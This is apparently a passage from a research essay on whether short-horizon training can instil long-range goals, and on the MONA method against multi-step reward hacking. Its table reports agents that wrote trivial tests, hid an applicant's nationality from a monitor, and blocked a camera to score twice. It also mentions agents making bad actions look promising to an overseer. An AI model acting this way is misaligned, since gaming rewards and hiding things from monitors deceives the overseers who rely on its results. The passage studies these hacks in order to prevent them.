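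The same unreliability would affect the behaviour developers want. Keeping a commitment for a month, or protecting a system through thousands of changes, also requires many actions to fit together. If the training signal cannot establish a harmful long-range plan, it cannot establish a beneficial one of the same length and complexity either. An agent that could carry out neither kind of plan might not scheme, but it would be unsafe to leave in charge of anything important.

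Both inferences rely on the weak assumption that a long-range goal needs a long-range training signal. An agent can compare its situation with its goal at each step and choose an action that brings the two closer. It can use the same rule at step 10 and step 10,000, and the rule corrects earlier mistakes. Pursuing a goal this way is more like balancing a robot than choosing 50 exact actions in advance. Training on short tasks can teach such a rule, just as the model trained on chains of maths problems also improved on longer, unchained problems. Chaos would therefore not prevent an agent from pursuing a goal for a long time, whether or not its developers intended the goal.

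Training on short tasks may be less effective at giving the agent the right goal. Two goals can lead to the same actions in every short task and differ only in situations that arise late, for instance after the agent has gained access to a company's accounts. Training that never reaches those situations can't show which goal the agent has learned. This problem comes from what the training covers, so it would remain even if the dynamics were perfectly stable.

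A wrong reward is a more direct source of consistent misbehaviour. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what the developers wanted. Better training reduces only the first part. They therefore recommend relatively more work on badly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Long-range training that works well also makes elaborate reward hacking easier to learn.

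### Training on short horizons by design

Process rewards shorten the path between an action and its reward. But ordinary reinforcement learning with such rewards still adds up the rewards of later steps, so an agent can learn to set up a high score in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose removing that incentive. The name stands for *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. At step $i$, training favours the action $a_i$ that maximises

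$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a trained model or a fixed rule. The estimate must not use the observed consequences of the action, unlike a critic, which learns from them.

MONA avoids the difficulty with long rollouts because neither derivatives nor credit pass from one step to another, so there is no long chain to which premises 1 and 2 could apply. The agent can also learn from the first step of a task it never completes. In the spring example, an overseer who knows that the spring will return twice the effort gives an approval of $2\theta$ for winding it by $\theta$. The effort costs $\theta$, so the gradient at step 0 is +1, which is correct. For the bricklayer, an overseer who understands wear could give lower approval to heavy work in the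 first year. For a language model, however, one step may contain thousands of tokens, and MONA does not determine which tokens deserve the credit.

Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for safety rather than to deal with chaos. They tested it on three tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning finds a multi-step reward hack:

| Task | What ordinary training learned |
|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Write tests so simple that almost any program passes |
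| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the text, out of a monitor's sight |
| Push a block to a target in a small grid world watched by a camera | Block the camera, then score twice |

MONA avoided the hack in all three tasks. In the programming task, its agents earned less of the measured reward than ordinary agents but did much better on high-quality tests not used in training. MONA could still work well when approval was noisy. When approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step hacking could return, because agents could again be rewarded for setting up later results. The two tasks that used a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) had only two steps each, so they provide no evidence about rollouts of hundreds of steps.

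Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA's training objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to influence the approval it receives now, for instance by making a bad action look promising, so MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. If the model learned a tendency to plan multi-step hacks elsewhere, such as in pretraining, MONA does not remove it.

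MONA's main drawback is that it discourages good strategies the overseer cannot recognise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer judging that move in advance would probably have disapproved, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems because they consider the risks too limited to justify the possible loss of performance.

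Chaos also limits how far ahead an overseer can predict. On the logistic map, where errors double at each step on average, someone who knows the state to within a millionth can predict it for only about 20 steps. No overseer could say which action now will produce a particular state 50 steps later. But an overseer can approve actions whose later effects are predictable, such as bringing the map to its equilibrium and holding it there.
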